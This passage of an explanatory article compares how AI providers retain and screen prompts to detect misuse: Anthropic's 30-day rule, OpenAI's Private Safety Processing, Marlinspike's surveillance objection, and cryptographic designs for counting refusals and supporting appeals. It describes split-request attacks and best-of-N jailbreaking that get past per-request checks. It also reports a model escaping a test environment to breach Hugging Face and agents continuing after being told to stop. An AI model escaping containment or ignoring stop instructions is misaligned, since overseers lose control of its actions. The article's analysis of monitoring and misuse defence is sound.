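| Investigate | The text of suspicious requests and of others around them | The suspect and anyone the text mentions |
| Act on an account | Which account sent each refused request | Users with refusals, including mistaken ones |
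| Correct a wrong refusal | The request and the reason for refusing it | The user who appeals |
| Report to the authorities | The material and the sender's identity | The sender, who may be innocent |
| Learn about new misuse | Examples that the check allowed | Users whose requests the provider examines |

An attacker can get past a check on single requests by splitting an attack into parts that look harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A network administrator might ask either question. The provider needs some record of the first question, which passed the check, to notice that the same person asked both.

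Investigators need even more context. Gizmodo describes cases that OpenAI found. In one, a crime network, reportedly in Cambodia, used AI to streamline its work. In another, a Russian influence operation had ChatGPT write prompts for video models. A request to write a video prompt is unlikely to resemble anything on a blocklist.

Providers also report some findings to the authorities. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, a small team at OpenAI reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others, and may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. A provider that knew only that it had refused a request would have no image to review or report.

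To learn about new misuse, the provider has to examine requests that the check allowed. In the earlier example with a million requests, almost 999,000 passed, including ten disallowed ones that the check missed. If the provider read a random 1% of those that passed, it would read about 10,000 requests and have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. Starting from victims' complaints would be more efficient, but the provider could do that only after someone had been harmed.

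### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR), a service term under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and responses after handling them. ZDR is a weaker promise than an oblivious check, because the provider's software still reads every request. But it leaves the provider without the records it needs for most of the tasks in the table.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models, which were then Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its new policy was to keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that shows only across many requests. Another is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of small rewordings of a prompt to find one that the model will answer.

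By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a member of a small approved group can open it, and a log that reviewers can't alter or suppress records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible customers can add encryption keys they manage themselves and receive logs of who accessed their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* adds that Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety and not to train new models on it.

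Because Anthropic has access to the full text, it can do every task in the table, but its customers have to depend on its rules. The access log protects them better against a curious employee than against the company itself, because the company chooses the reviewers and decides what to flag. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

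Courts can demand stored data too. According to the same article, a court in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this didn't affect ZDR customers, because it had never kept their data.

Anthropic said in an August risk report that it expected the rule to be unpopular. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, and so did the ARC Prize Foundation, which would have had to expose its private test questions to run its verified tests.

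### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI took a different approach in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August. PSP looks for patterns across related requests while the customer keeps the text. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide for buyers, describes how it stores the records. Together, the two accounts give these steps:

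1. **Select.** A safety classifier flags a prompt and its answer, or a sampling rule picks them.
2. **Store.** PSP encrypts both and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they stay for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record, but no copy.
3. **Connect.** Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related records.
4. **Alert.** OpenAI receives the category and severity of a suspected problem, while the customer receives the full alert.
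5. **Respond.** OpenAI decides whether to act on the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and may share them with OpenAI to appeal.

If the customer turns on its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a stored record. The August preview also described an option to keep the records on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

OpenAI promises that its staff can't read the text, but its software must still decrypt each record to scan it for misuse, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* stresses. Encrypted storage therefore doesn't show customers what happens during the scan. Running the scan inside an attested TEE would let them check which code reads their records. OpenAI has since published a white paper on PSP, which Miller mentions as a forerunner of its private inference tests.

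The system also moves some of the loss of privacy from the customer to its users. If Ann's school used PSP, OpenAI's staff couldn't read her request for a Macbeth essay, but the school would get the full alert and could look up what she wrote. Appeals also reduce users' privacy, because the school can clear up a mistake only by reading the request and perhaps sending it to OpenAI.

PSP works best when the customer wants to stop the misuse, which is often the case, for instance when an employee breaks the rules or someone steals a password. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports attempted misuse through stolen business accounts and says it is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A malicious customer is a harder problem. OpenAI requires customers to keep the records for the full 30 days, but whoever controls the storage can delete them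 early. The index might show that records are missing, but it couldn't restore the text.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, cites the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who says that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI leaves the case with the customer and keeps the alert. Gogia expects verification to be harder than building such a system. The limited alert makes it harder to learn about new kinds of misuse, because it gives only a category and a severity, and a new kind of misuse has no category yet.

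### Where the two companies stand

OpenAI began offering PSP to business customers in phases on 22 September 2026. By then, Anthropic had announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which also keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the system as a public beta.

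The 30-day rule remains Anthropic's default. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it applies to the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention (ZDR) for their own internal applications. Anthropic's real-time filters still check those requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption.

OpenAI's default is closer to Anthropic's than the argument over ZDR suggests. OpenAI keeps logs of requests from businesses' software for up to 30 days unless it has approved the customer for an exemption. It can also withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, with advance written notice. The main arrangements are:

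| Arrangement | Where the text stays | Who or what can review it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its most capable models | With Anthropic or the cloud platform, for at least 30 days | Automated systems, then approved staff if they flag it |
| Anthropic's EFS | In the customer's cloud storage, for 30 days | Automated systems and the customer |
| OpenAI's default for businesses' software | With OpenAI, usually for up to 30 days | Automated systems, then staff if they flag it |
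| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | In the customer's cloud storage, for 30 days if PSP selects it | Automated systems and the customer |
| OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP | With OpenAI, encrypted | Automated systems, and staff only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if its classifiers flag it | OpenAI's staff |

OpenAI uses the last arrangement only when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under every arrangement, it keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them.

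None of the ZDR options covers the companies' consumer chatbots, so someone who pastes a medical history into a personal ChatGPT or Claude account gets the ordinary retention terms.

### Marlinspike's objection

Moxie Marlinspike, who built the messaging app Signal, objects to monitoring users in the first place. He now runs Confer, a chat service whose conversations he says only the user can read. In an interview reported in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026), he said AI companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst to human reviewers. He called the result larger and more efficient than any earlier system of mass surveillance.

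Marlinspike would monitor the models instead. AI companies would train narrow models, each to detect one kind of bad behavior, and use them to check the general models. His interviewer, Tyler Cowen, mentioned a case in which an OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, and asked whether using AI to watch AI counts as a solution. Marlinspike said it does.

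PSP addresses part of the objection by hiding the highest-scoring requests from OpenAI's staff, but it doesn't stop the scoring. A customer that would never hand over its records might even accept a broader scan because nobody at OpenAI can read the records.

Monitoring the model rather than the user makes most sense when the model misbehaves on its own, such as when an agent carries on after its user tells it to stop. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for PSP, and detecting it doesn't require judging whether the user is a criminal. But if a user asks for malware and the model writes it, the narrow monitor has to read an answer that shows most of what was asked. It could block the answer without revealing who the user is. If it also reports the account, it is monitoring the user.

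Tinfoil, a private AI service, already does something close to this. According to its *Security and Privacy FAQ*, automated safeguards review the model's responses inside a TEE. Tinfoil may then receive a violation flag and a conversation ID, which it can link to the user's account, but not the conversation itself.

Monitoring models works less well against Houze's example, because each reply might be harmless and only the combination suggests an attack. The monitor would need to remember the user's earlier conversation. The providers are right that detecting some attacks requires this kind of memory. But Houze's example is hypothetical, and Anthropic's list of attack types doesn't show how many attacks a check on single requests would miss. Without that number, it is hard to say whether the benefit justifies keeping records of everyone, which is the stronger part of Marlinspike's complaint.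 A provider should at least try to manage with less than the full text.

### What a count of refusals could do

The smallest record a provider could keep is how many times it has refused each account. A blocklisted check can easily support this if the server can see when the check refuses a request.

Suppose the million requests in the earlier example come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 requests each. Ten accounts belong to misusers, who each send ten disallowed requests, and the check catches 90% of those. Another 50 belong to people such as malware analysts, whose harmless requests fail 5% of the time because they are close to the list. Everyone else has a false reject rate of 0.1%. If refusals are independent, the provider can expect these results:

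| Refusals before a report | Ordinary users reported | Analysts reported | Misusers reported | Chance that a misuser gets a request through first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 946 | 50 | 10 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 44 | 10 | 27% |
| 5 | 0 | 28 | 10 | 41% |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 57% |

A threshold of three protects almost all ordinary users, which makes the count far more useful than a single refusal. But about four in five of the reported accounts would still be innocent, and most would belong to analysts, whose counts mainly reflect their jobs.

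Half-Moon Cookie also reveals which blocklist entry a request matched, but that wouldn't reliably separate attackers from analysts. An attacker who rewords one prompt keeps matching the same entry, and so does an analyst who studies one family of malware.

A count of refusals works well against best-of-N jailbreaking, because most of the variations fail. It doesn't help in Houze's example, where the count stays at zero. There the provider would need a way to add up requests that pass.

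In principle, the provider could do this without reading the total. A private filter could score each request by how much it might contribute to an attack, then split the score into two random-looking shares, one for the client and one for the server. For example, suppose the shares are added modulo 23 and the question about the software weakness scores 6. The client gets 15 and the server gets 14, which add up to 29, which is 6 modulo 23. The question about remote access scores 7, so the client gets 20 and the server gets 10.

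Each side then adds its own shares modulo 23. The client gets 15 + 20 = 35, which leaves 12, and the server gets 14 + 10 = 24, which leaves 1. A garbled circuit adds 12 and 1 to get 13 and reveals to the server only that the total exceeds a limit of 12.

This design would have to stop the client from changing its shares, and it would need a neural network in the circuit to compute the scores, with the overhead described earlier. It would also flag a security tester who asked the same questions on a customer's behalf. Most importantly, it would give every user a running score. Nobody could read the score while it stayed below the limit, but Marlinspike's objection would still apply.

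Appeals are easier to support. Before the check, the client could send the server a cryptographic hash of its request combined with a random number. If the server refused the request, the client could later reveal the request and the number, and anyone could confirm that they match the hash. The private check would also have to compute the hash from the request it screens, or a malicious client could send the hash of a harmless request and appeal with that instead. Only users who appealed would give up their privacy, but the provider would reveal something about the blocklist if it explained its decision.

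The other tasks depend on text that a private check is meant to hide. An investigator who knows only that an account had three refusals has a reason to be suspicious, but no evidence of what the person was trying to do. A report to the police would lack that evidence too. Counting refusals by blocklist entry would help the list's operator find entries that cause too many refusals, but it wouldn't reveal misuse that the list doesn't cover. To find that misuse, the operator would still need examples from users, victims or researchers who are willing to share them.
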